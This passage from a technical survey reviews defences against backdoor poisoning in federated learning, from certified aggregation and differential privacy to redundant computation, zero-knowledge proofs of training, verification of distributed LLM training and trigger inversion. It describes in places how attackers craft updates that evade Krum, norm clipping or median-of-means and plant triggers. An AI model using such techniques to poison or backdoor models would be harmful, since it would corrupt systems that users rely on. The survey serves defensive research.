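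*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds two steps before CRFL's clipping and noise. The server first lowers the weight of participants whose past updates resemble one another, on the assumption that attackers share a goal, and then takes a weighted geometric median. It then clips the model and adds noise as CRFL does, with the same noise level and clipping schedule that CRFL used on the loan data. The radius formula is nearly the same as CRFL's, with the attacker's final weight in place of $a_i$, so it inherits the problem of weights that depend on the updates. A lone attacker may also escape the first step because there is no accomplice whose updates resemble its own.

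Zhou and colleagues define a model's certified radius as the largest radius of any test input. A model could therefore score well because of one easy loan application, even if the radii for the rest were close to zero. Certified accuracy at a stated radius, which they also report, is more informative for comparing methods.

Fang and Chen attacked neural networks trained with CRFL on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. CRFL's convexity assumption does not hold for these networks. With noise of 0.001 per parameter, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. They then raised the noise until the computed radius covered the trigger in every round. This stopped the attack in most rounds, but accuracy was nearly half lower than with plain averaging.

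They also used CRFL to test which parts of their attack mattered. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training on triggered images succeeded 51% of the time after 50 rounds. Flipping the signs of some unimportant weights raised this to 71%, and fitting the trigger to the model raised it to 99%. They still recommend CRFL as well as Bulyan, so CRFL may be useful in practice even where its theorem does not apply.

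### Differential privacy as a limit on participants

CRFL clips the model but does not limit the size of each participant's update. A server that clips every update instead can bound a participant's influence, whatever the participant does with its data. Federated learning with differential privacy already clips each update, although it does so for privacy rather than security.

A randomised training algorithm $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private at the level of participants if, for any two federations $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one participant and any set $E$ of possible models,

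$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means no participant can make any outcome much more likely, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. In the standard algorithm, the server clips each update to a maximum length of $S$, sums the updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every parameter of the sum. A participant can then shift the sum by at most $S$ in a round. The guarantee weakens with each round, and an accounting method calculates the overall guarantee for all rounds together.

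The definition also applies to the set of models that label a given photograph as a speed-limit sign, so privacy limits how much a participant can change the probability of that prediction. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to turn this limit into certificates for federated learning. Its guarantee covers arbitrary poisoning by a limited number of participants and doesn't require a convex loss or a limit on the trigger.

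The derivation uses group privacy, which applies the definition once for each malicious participant. For $f$ participants, $\varepsilon$ becomes $f\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ becomes

$$\delta_f=\frac{e^{f\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the probabilities that a newly trained model gives an input the top label and the runner-up. After $f$ participants turn malicious, the new probabilities satisfy

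$$p'_y\ge e^{-f\varepsilon}(p_y-\delta_f),\qquad p'_z\le e^{f\varepsilon}p_z+\delta_f .$$

Requiring the first bound to exceed the second and writing $c=\delta/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ gives

$$f<\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_y+c}{p_z+c}.$$

The table shows the largest whole number $f$ that satisfies this inequality for $\delta=10^{-5}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | $p_y=0.70$, $p_z=0.10$ | $p_y=0.95$, $p_z=0.02$ |
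|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 190 |

These limits apply when replacing an honest participant with a malicious one counts as a single change. Under some privacy definitions, only adding or removing a participant counts as a single change, so a replacement is two changes, which halves the limits.

The probabilities in the formula are over the noise added throughout training, so the server cannot estimate them from a single trained model. It would have to train many times and then predict by vote. This takes more computation than CRFL, where the copies come from one finished model. Publishing all the models would also weaken the privacy that the noise was meant to provide.

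A different guarantee applies to a single model. Suppose honest training produces a model that misreads a particular stop sign bearing the trigger with probability 0.1%. If $f\varepsilon=3$, malicious participants can raise this probability to at most 2%, plus the small term $\delta_f$. At $f\varepsilon=7$ the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Xie and colleagues call this kind of bound certified attack inefficacy, and they extend it from 2019 work by Ma and colleagues on private learning from pooled data.

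They tested both guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and tweets. Stronger privacy always improved the bound on the attacker's success. It raised the number of participants that a prediction could withstand only up to a point, after which the lost accuracy outweighed the smaller $\varepsilon$. In the formula, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would double this limit if the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.1, but if the added noise brings them to 0.3 and 0.2, the limit drops from four participants to two. Uneven data also lowered the limit by making the model less accurate.

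Clipping each layer separately and clipping the update as a whole led to different certificates at the same privacy level, so $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ does not fully determine how robust a model is.

### Sharper accounting and its cost

Group privacy is a wasteful way to analyse Gaussian noise, because $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ summarises a whole curve in two numbers. Suppose that one participant can shift the outcome of training by no more than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, this corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.34$, and the formula above certifies vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 against two participants. A direct calculation with overlapping normal curves gives

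$$f<\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_z)}{2\times0.1}=9.03,$$

so the same training actually withstands nine.

Two later papers improve this analysis. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues (2023) refined group privacy for Gaussian noise with random sampling, for attackers who poison individual examples. Saxena and colleagues (2026) connected the statistical tests behind such certificates to the full privacy curve, which makes it practical to analyse many training steps together.

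Even with better accounting, the noise must be large. If every participant takes part in all of 100 rounds, keeping its total influence to a tenth of a standard deviation requires $\sigma=100$. The server then adds noise of $100S$ to each parameter of the summed updates. For a million parameters, the noise vector is about $100{,}000\,S$ long, so the server must average over 100,000 participants to make the noise as short as one clipped update. This is only a rough estimate, since training can tolerate noise that averages out over rounds, and random sampling of participants reduces the noise needed. Still, it suggests that a system with 100,000 participants would have a guarantee against only nine attackers. This would do little to protect a phone app, where one person can register many accounts, and organisations in a small federation could hardly train under that much noise.

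FLAME, a defence that Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, relies on a similar argument but tries to use less noise. The server clusters the updates, discards outliers, clips the rest to the median length and adds Gaussian noise. The claim is that enough noise makes a backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one. The principle is sound, but the strength of the protection depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the server averages 100 updates of length at most $S$ and adds noise with standard deviation $S/1000$ to each parameter. One attacker can shift the average by $S/100$, or ten standard deviations of the noise, which makes the backdoored and clean models almost perfectly distinguishable.

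In FLAME, one malicious update can also change how the server treats many honest updates, by altering the clusters or the median length. Its influence can then exceed its own clipped length, which determines how much noise is needed. FLAME's clustering and clipping may well stop real attacks, but its noise should not count as a certificate unless the analysis includes those steps.

### Noise on the training examples

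A trainer that holds all the data can add noise to the examples instead of the model. This extends randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. In RAB, by Weber and colleagues (2020), the trainer makes many noisy copies of the entire training set, trains a model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. An attack then amounts to moving the whole training set, treated as one long vector, by a limited distance.

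If the attacker changes $m$ examples by length $b$ each and also puts a trigger of length $b$ into the test input, the total distance is $b\sqrt{m+1}$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the top label survives if

$$\frac{b\sqrt{m+1}}{\sigma}<\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_z)}{2}.$$

For $b=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, even a prediction with 99.9% of the votes is certified against only one poisoned example. Certifying it against 100 would require $\sigma$ above 3 per pixel, when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

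The subsampling in Rose and Oprea's method reduces the problem, because any given sample, or bag, omits most of the poisoned examples. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), had already combined bags with random flips of features and labels, but only for discrete features. Its certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain number of features, regardless of the size of each change.

The newer framework has four separate limits on the attacker:

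- the number of training examples it alters
- how far it changes the input in each of them
- how far it changes their labels
- how far it changes the test input

To certify a prediction, the trainer needs a bound on how much the attack can change the distribution of the noisy data. Rose and Oprea measure this change with f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence (here f is a convex function, not the number of attackers). They bound the divergence for a bag with $j$ poisoned examples, then average these bounds, weighting each by the probability of its $j$. This avoids comparing every possible bag, and handling another kind of noise or attack requires only a new bound for each $j$.

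Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and each bag contains 100 examples. The noise and changes are again $\sigma=0.5$ and $b=1$. The simplest f-divergence is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. For a bag with $j$ poisoned examples, the total variation is $2\Phi(b\sqrt j/2\sigma)-1$. The bounds for small $j$ are as follows.

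| Poisoned examples in the bag | Probability | Total variation with noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.84 | 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.92 | 1 |

Averaged over all bags, the attack can change any vote share by at most 0.48 with noise and 0.63 without it. The top label's share can fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so a certificate needs a lead of 0.96 with noise and 1.27 without it. A lead cannot exceed 1, so bags alone certify nothing in this case, while adding noise makes it possible to certify almost unanimous votes. A trigger in the test input makes certification harder, because sampling can leave out a poisoned training example but not the test input.

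In experiments on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacker could change both training images and the test image by length 1 but could not change labels. RAB's certified accuracy was already trivial when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method still certified over 45% of test images when 2% were poisoned. Against attackers who changed labels but not test images, the new method certified some predictions with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned.

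The gains were smaller on harder tasks. Adding noise to labels beat plain bags only when there were two classes. With ten classes of digits, the certificates were clearly larger when the change to each image was limited to length 1, but at length 2 they were almost the same as with no limit. Turning four pixels from black to white is already a change of length 2. Certification also takes a lot of computation, as it required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

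### When one participant controls a whole dataset

The certificates for noisy training data hold only for a limited number of altered examples. They fail in federated learning, as votes over hashed examples do, because one malicious participant can poison all of its data. A participant with 60 MNIST images can move the training set by an L2 distance of up to $28\sqrt{60}\approx217$. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, that is more than 430 standard deviations, while a near-unanimous vote tolerates about three.

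In ordinary federated learning, only the participants have their examples, so the server would have to ask them to add the noise and draw the bags of examples. A malicious participant can ignore the request, or skip training and send any update it wants. The server could draw random groups of participants instead, but that is the voting method of Ensemble FL, and adding noise to the examples would not strengthen its guarantee.

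The certificates are easier to transfer when participants upload their examples to a trainer, as they do in Google's newer keyboard system. The trainer can then sample the examples, add the noise, and accept at most $u$ examples from each participant, so a certificate against $m$ altered examples covers $m/u$ participants. In the training set of about 13,000 images of 1s and 7s, 2% is 260 images, which covers four malicious participants if each uploads at most 60, keeps the correct labels, and changes no image by more than length 1. The trainer can enforce the cap on uploads, but it cannot check the other two conditions without the original images.

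## Redundant computation and cryptographic proofs of honest work

Clipping and noise limit what a dishonest participant can achieve. A server can also check that participants did the assigned work, either by giving the same work to several of them or by requiring a cryptographic proof. These checks can rule out false updates, but an attacker can still choose its own training data, which is often enough to plant a backdoor.

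### Computing every gradient 2f + 1 times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assumes a cluster in which the server hands out examples to participating machines that own no data. Suppose three machines process a batch of three examples, one machine may be malicious, and the model has a single parameter. The gradients on the three examples are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. If each machine computed only one gradient, the server could not check any of them. In DRACO, every machine computes all three and sends the sum, 0.6. If the malicious machine sends 40 instead, the server receives 0.6, 0.6 and 40, and keeps the value that two machines sent. It would also discard 0.6001, whereas a median or trimmed mean lets small deviations through.

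Two copies would not be enough, because the server could not determine which of two different sums was false. More generally, if only $2f$ machines compute a gradient, $f$ malicious ones can all report the same false value. The server then receives what it would receive if that value were true and the other $f$ machines were malicious. Chen and colleagues prove that no way of encoding the gradients avoids this, so at least $2f+1$ machines must compute each one.

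Larger clusters work in groups of $2f+1$ machines. With 15 machines and $f=1$, each of five groups handles a fifth of the batch, and the server adds up the five majority results. Every machine does three times as much work as it would without redundancy. A second scheme, the cyclic code, also works when $2f+1$ does not divide the number of machines. It arranges the gradients in a circle, and each machine computes $2f+1$ neighbouring ones and sends a weighted sum of them. The weights are chosen so that $2f$ known combinations of all the messages equal zero when every machine is honest. If any combination is not zero, the server uses the values of the combinations to identify the machines that sent false messages, then recovers the true sum from the other machines' messages.

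Either way, every training step is exactly what honest machines would have produced. The final model is therefore the same as in an honest run, whatever the loss function, and it gives the same answers to inputs with triggers. A machine cannot plant a backdoor by sending false gradients, even with the small, sustained bias that defeats the median.

Redundancy adds computation. Chen and colleagues trained a large image classifier on 45 machines, five of them malicious. Their timings add up to about 68 seconds per step with the repetition code, 30 with plain averaging and 254 with the geometric median, which was slow to compute. The repetition code raised the machines' own computing time from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per step. The redundancy needed grows with the number of attackers. To withstand 100, 201 machines would have to compute every gradient.

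### Fewer copies without exact recovery

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller groups, drawn at random, and tolerates attackers winning some of the votes. If 10% of a large cluster is malicious, a random group of three has a malicious majority about 2.8% of the time, and a group of five about 0.9%. The server then passes the winning gradients, far fewer of which are false, to a robust aggregation rule. With groups of about $3+2\log_2 f$ machines, the number of false winners stays roughly constant as the number of attackers $f$ grows. For 100 attackers, each gradient is computed 17 times instead of 201, provided attackers make up only a small fraction of the cluster.

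This gives up exact recovery. The theorem only bounds the distance between the server's gradient and the true one, so a small bias can again build up over many rounds. DETOX also draws its groups only once, so attackers who by chance hold a majority in one group keep it throughout training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own aggregation rule.

Random groups offer little protection if the attacker can see them before deciding which machines to corrupt. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assumes such an attacker. With 15 machines in groups of three, two corrupted machines in the same group control a fifth of the batch. ByzShield instead cuts the batch into 25 parts and gives each part to three machines, so each machine has five. It uses Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, to ensure that no two machines share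 more than one part. Two corrupted machines can then outvote the honest one on at most one of the 25 parts.

The table shows the largest share of gradients that attackers can falsify in this cluster.

| Malicious machines, of 15 | ByzShield | Fixed groups of three | No redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
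| 7 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

With six or more attackers, ByzShield does worse than no redundancy. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy group DRACO with schemes that assume attackers are placed at random, but DRACO's theorem covers any choice of $f$ machines. Their training experiments measured accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the model and did not include backdoors.

All these votes are simplest when honest machines return exactly the same numbers, but different chips may not. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest treating nearly equal answers as the same. That would presumably let an attacker make changes smaller than the tolerance.

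### When the attacker owns the data

Redundancy works only if somebody other than the attacker can repeat the computation. Rajput and colleagues explicitly assume that the server owns the data and can read all of it. In ordinary federated learning, only the participant has its training examples, so nobody else can compute its gradient.

Uploading the examples would make replication possible but would not remove the backdoor. Suppose a participant uploads photographs of stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed-limit signs. Every machine that processes them computes the same gradient, so the vote is unanimous and DRACO trains the backdoor into the model, as an honest run would. Similarly, replication protects a company that trains on web text in its own datacentre from faulty or hijacked machines, but not from poisoned documents.

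### Proofs that an update is small

Participants can prove facts about their updates without sharing their data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce a limit on the length of each update under secure aggregation, where the server cannot see individual updates and so cannot clip them.

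A participant first commits to every parameter of its update, which hides the values from the server and prevents the participant from changing them later. The server can combine these commitments into a commitment to the sum, and it learns only that sum. The participant then commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares are correct and add up to less than $B^2$, where $B$ is the limit on the update's length.

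It must also prove that each parameter is small by itself, because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large number. If it wrapped around at 97, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 100, which would count as 3. Standard secure aggregation hides updates behind random masks that cancel out in the sum, and a malicious participant could use inconsistent masks to change the sum at will. RoFL also prevents this, by letting the server check that the masks cancel.

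For a model with 262,000 parameters, the proof takes 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 on a weak one. The participant uploads 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server spends about 20 seconds checking each participant.

A limit on each individual parameter takes less computation to check, because the server can demand proofs for only a random sample, chosen after the participant has committed to its update. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in a hundred million chance of missing them all. Sampling cuts the participant's time from 154 seconds to 9. Lycklama and colleagues concede that an attack on only a few parameters could escape the check, but they consider such an attack hard to construct.

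The proof shows only that the update is within the limit. In tests, enforcing the limit stopped model replacement in a single round. It also limited a malicious participant in every round to below 10% success at changing the labels of common inputs. But attacks on rare inputs still worked. With one malicious participant among the 30 in each round, a digit classifier learned to read European-style sevens as ones, with 50% success after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, one among 40 needed 500 rounds to reach 50% success at getting Southwest planes labelled as trucks. Adding a pixel trigger to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack began to work on them too.

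These attacks needed little more than poisoned data. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a suitable limit removes most of the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. They also argue that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices in a very large federation to take part in round after round, although this does not help a small federation of hospitals.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs for a stricter condition. The server trains a reference model $w_S$ on clean data of its own, and participant $i$ proves that its model $w_i$ satisfies

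$$\lVert w_i-w_S\rVert\le\tau_e,\qquad \frac{w_i\cdot w_S}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_S\rVert}\ge\tau_c .$$

The model must therefore be close to the reference and point in a similar direction. But participants receive $w_S$ and both thresholds to construct the proof, so an attacker can search for the strongest backdoor that still passes.

### Proofs that a declared program ran

A proof can also cover the training itself. The participant commits to its dataset, the starting model and the training program, and proves for each step that $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla\ell(w_t;b_t)$, where $b_t$ is the batch the program prescribes. The program has to fix the batch order and all random choices, because otherwise a dishonest participant could try many runs and choose which one to submit.

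Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, however many steps it covered.

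Such a proof would rule out every update that does not come from training on the committed data. The commitment fixes the data but does not show that the labels are right, so a participant can commit to mislabelled stop signs and give a valid proof that it trained on them. The commitment may still help if someone later discovers the trigger, because the participant cannot swap its dataset for a clean one before an audit.

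### Language-model training over the internet

Several projects train language models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. Full proofs of training would be far too slow for models of this size, so the projects use checks that require less computation.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Outside contributors generate answers to mathematics and programming problems, and separate training nodes compute the updates. Contributors send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each answer. A validator runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares fingerprints. This comparison exposes a contributor who used a different model, but it does not check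 the training nodes, the choice of problems or the starting model, and a backdoor could enter through any of them.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) checks whole training programs by having several providers run the same one. If their results differ, they use binary search to find the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A referee recomputes only that operation. A single honest provider can expose a false result, whereas DRACO needs an honest majority because its server only counts votes. The providers must obtain identical numbers on different chips, so Verde includes software that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. Like DRACO, Verde does not detect poisoned data that is part of the declared program.

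In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), contributors train on text and send updates, which validators score mainly by how much they lower the model's loss. This gives contributors a reason to do useful work. But like a convergence theorem, the score does not rule out backdoors, so an update that also helps to plant one can still score well.

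### Voting inside secure computation

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) does certify predictions, by combining cryptography with a majority vote. It builds on secure multiparty computation, in which organisations split their data into shares and distribute them among several servers. The servers compute on the shares without being able to read the data, and the strongest protocols of this kind guarantee a correct result even if one server cheats.

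When used for ordinary training, this protects the data but still trains the model on any poisoned examples. In one test, 20 organisations trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. One organisation added 100 images of 1s with a white corner pixel, labelled as 7s. During testing, the resulting model labelled every 1 with that pixel as a 7.

In SafeNet, each organisation trains a model on its own data and shares the model rather than the data. The servers discard models that do badly on a pooled validation set, and the rest vote on each input. The certificate is the usual one for majority voting, with one organisation per group. SafeNet needs no proof that anyone trained honestly, because the certificate already allows for any answer from a malicious organisation's model. In the same test, the backdoor had no success when up to nine of the 20 organisations were malicious.

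A malicious organisation can affect more than its own vote only through the filter, because it supplies some of the validation examples. With two malicious organisations out of ten, an honest model that is right 63% of the time would still score about 50% if it failed on every poisoned validation example, well above the 30% threshold in Chaudhari and colleagues' worked example. With few validation examples, an honest model could still fail the filter by chance, so the scheme is safe only with high probability.

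Training with SafeNet is much faster than with ordinary secure computation, because the slowest part happens outside the secure computation. For a small network that classifies images of clothing, SafeNet was 39 times faster than ten passes of secure training. Predictions took longer, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers must run every model.

The certificate is weakest where honest models already disagree. On clothing images that models found hard to classify, an attacker controlling one organisation in ten got its chosen label 32% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, ten organisations started from the same pretrained model and retrained only its last layer. The vote was right on 62.8% of images, but it was guaranteed to stay right on only 51.9% if one organisation was malicious, and on 39.8% if two were. The guarantee assumes that nobody tampered with the pretrained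 model.

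## Hardening or cleaning the trained model

Since poisoned data can pass every check on computation, some defences let malicious updates in and counter the backdoor itself. Honest participants can train the model to ignore likely triggers, the server can fine-tune the finished model on clean data, or a user can work out each answer from the model's outputs on other inputs. All three approaches have some theory behind them, but only the theory for the last covers every backdoor, and it applies only if the correct answers follow a simple formula.

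### Training against recovered triggers

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, rely on the honest participants. When one of them receives the shared model, it searches for small patterns that change the model's answers, a technique known as trigger inversion. It does not need to know whether there is a backdoor or what the trigger looks like. To turn images of one class into another class $t$, it looks for a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Stamping an image $x$ gives

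$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta ,$$

and the participant adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ to minimise

$$\ell\bigl(w;(x',t)\bigr)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model labels stamped images as $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. If a small mask is enough to produce the label $t$, the two classes are close together for this model, and a backdoor is either easy to plant or already present.

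Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, too many to search in every round, so the participant starts with one pattern per target class, uses the results to pick promising pairs, and stores the distances for later rounds. It searches in both directions if it has more than five images of each class, and otherwise only from the class it has.

It then stamps the patterns on its own images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the stamped and clean images together. The server needs no clean data. It averages the updates as usual without inspecting them individually, so the method should work with secure aggregation. To counter attacks that continue over many rounds, Zhang and colleagues have the finished model give no answer if its highest class probability is below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the dataset.

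### What FLIP's theorems prove

The proof covers one honest and one malicious participant who train a linear classifier. It compares a round of training with the defence to the same round without it, and the malicious update is identical in both. Let $\Delta W$ be the resulting difference in the weights, so that $(x\Delta W)_i$ is the change in the score of label $i$ on input $x$. The loss with respect to a label $y$ then changes from $\mathcal L$ to $\mathcal L'$, where

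$$\min_i (x\Delta W)_i-(x\Delta W)_y\;\le\;\mathcal L'-\mathcal L\;\le\;\max_i (x\Delta W)_i-(x\Delta W)_y .$$

For triggered inputs, $y$ is the attacker's label, so a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. A second theorem gives a limit on how far the recovered trigger may differ from the real one in any pixel. Within that limit, the lower bound, summed over the triggered inputs, is at least zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate must fall while accuracy on clean data stays similar.

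The inequalities do not support that conclusion. The lower bound is never above zero, because the smallest change in any label's score is at most the change in the score of $y$. So at best, the theorem shows that the defence does not reduce the loss on triggered inputs. The attack can still succeed even when the loss rises. Suppose the scores for a triggered stop sign are 6 for "speed limit" and 0 for each of two other labels, and hardening changes them to 4, 1 and 0. The lower bound is exactly zero and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.066, but the model still gives "speed limit" a probability of 94%.

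The condition on the recovered trigger is no easier to use, because nobody can check it without knowing the real trigger. Also, when the lower bound equals zero, the formula for the permitted difference reduces to zero divided by zero, barring ties. The theorem limits the rise in loss on clean inputs, but it does not show that this limit is small.

FLIP's theorems are much weaker than a certificate, which holds for every attack within its stated limit. They take one malicious update as given and establish only whether the defence raises or lowers a loss. They do not guarantee any label or attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues also consider only static triggers, meaning a fixed patch on the image, and leave reflections, combinations of ordinary objects and other changing triggers to future work.

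### FLIP in experiments

The measured results are far better than the theorems suggest. In the main tests, the server drew ten of 100 participants per round. After the model had converged, four of the ten were attackers in every round. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by attack success rate. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
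|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 100.0% | 80.4% / 100.0% | 77.8% / 84.7% |
| Krum | 97.6% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 40.3% / 18.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% / 20.6% | 74.6% / 35.4% | 74.9% / 68.7% |
| FLIP | 96.6% / 1.9% | 73.0% / 17.7% | 71.3% / 22.9% |
| FLIP without the threshold | 97.2% / 22.4% | 78.8% / 30.7% | 75.3% / 52.5% |
| Threshold without hardening | 96.9% / 51.8% | 79.7% / 98.5% | 72.9% / 83.1% |

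Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences fail in this setting, but in their own results Krum did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on Fashion-MNIST. FLIP's clear advantage is on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined the model's accuracy.

Much of FLIP's protection comes from refusing to answer. Without the threshold, the CIFAR-10 backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images. These figures count a refusal as a failed attack, but a car relying on the model to read a road sign would still get no answer. Raising the threshold on MNIST from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the attack success rate from 1.9% to 0.9% and reduced accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

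Another test supports the idea behind the second theorem, that the recovered trigger should resemble the real one. In a single-round attack on CIFAR-10, training against random patterns left the attack's success rate at about 81%. Training against the recovered patterns reduced it to 7.8%, and training against the real trigger, which honest participants would not normally have, reduced it to 2.6%.

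Zhang and colleagues also tested FLIP against an attacker who knows about it, runs the same search and plants a backdoor that responds to the recovered patterns. The attack's success rate stayed below 19% on all three datasets, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60%. This seems to be a weak attack, since honest participants are training against the same patterns it uses. A harder test would be a trigger that the search is unlikely to find, such as a faint pattern over the whole image, because the search favours small masks.

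### Stopping large updates and fine-tuning away small ones

A server with some clean data can instead fine-tune the finished model, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues combine this with robust aggregation in a defence they call Hammer and Anvil. Their reasoning concerns the deviation $D$ between malicious and honest updates. Robust aggregation or outlier detection stops a backdoor when $D$ exceeds some value $D_1$, because the malicious updates then stand out. Fine-tuning removes the backdoor when $D$ is below some value $D_2$, because the attack has then changed the model only slightly. An attack can succeed only if

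$$D_2\le D\le D_1 ,$$

and if $D_1$ is smaller than $D_2$, no attack can.

The abstract of the first version, from 2025, claimed that with the right parameters the combination "must succeed against any attack", although the paper left the size of the gap between $D_2$ and $D_1$ as a research question. The later version only conjectures that some combinations close the gap. It also argues that an attack that is optimal against the aggregation step is optimal against the whole defence, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the server will accept. If so, there would be no need to design separate attacks on the combination.

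One number per round is not enough to support this conclusion, however. Small deviations add up over many rounds, while fine-tuning happens once at the end. Fine-tuning on clean data may also leave a backdoor untouched, no matter how gradually the attackers planted it. In the two-weight classifier with weights (1, −5), clean inputs all have $x_2=0$, so the gradient on the second weight is zero and it stays at −5. Cleaning can therefore remove much more of one update than of another of equal length, and an attacker might do better with a smaller update in a direction where clean data give no gradient.

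Neural networks usually share weights between the backdoor and ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data can also change the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, an existing method that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. On federated models, it destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor until they also clipped the gradients. The clipped version removed a backdoor planted by one malicious participant out of 20, but on its own it failed against eight. The method requires the server to have clean data. In the main tests, the server had 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than each participant had.

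### An attacker who sees every honest update

To test the combination, Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker all the knowledge that the Byzantine threat model allows. Against Krum, the malicious participants all send the same update, so that the distances between them are zero. If $u_m$ is the update that would plant the backdoor and $\bar u$ is the average of the honest updates, they send

$$\alpha u_m+(1-\alpha)\bar u$$

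and make $\alpha$ as large as they can without losing the selection. With one attacker in 20, Krum chose the malicious update in every round, with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack even improved accuracy on clean images, because the malicious update contained the average of all the honest ones.

Norm clipping is easier to attack, because the attacker only needs to scale its update to the limit. Median-of-means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. Two attackers who sent very large updates shifted each of these medians slightly, and together the shifts planted the backdoor.

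The table shows how many of the 20 participants had to be malicious for an attack to succeed on CIFAR-10, as reported in the later version. Multi-Metrics is a detection method that compares updates on several measures. The last two columns are for the fine-tuned model, with eight attackers in cases where the defence held.

| Aggregation step | Attackers needed, no fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
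|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The top three combinations also kept the attack's success rate below 38% on unevenly divided data and on MNIST. But Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it works on more than half of the triggered images. When an attack failed completely in their first set of experiments, the model gave the attacker's label to about 5% of triggered images, so a rate of 35% means that a good part of the backdoor has survived. Norm clipping, which RoFL can enforce under secure aggregation, was not enough even with fine-tuning.

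Fine-tuning on less clean data removed more of the backdoor but also made the model much less accurate. With eight attackers, using 500 clean images instead of 2,000 reduced the success rate of a pixel trigger after Krum and fine-tuning from 36% to 20%, and reduced accuracy from 76% to 63%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the small dataset and overwrites what it had learned, including the backdoor.

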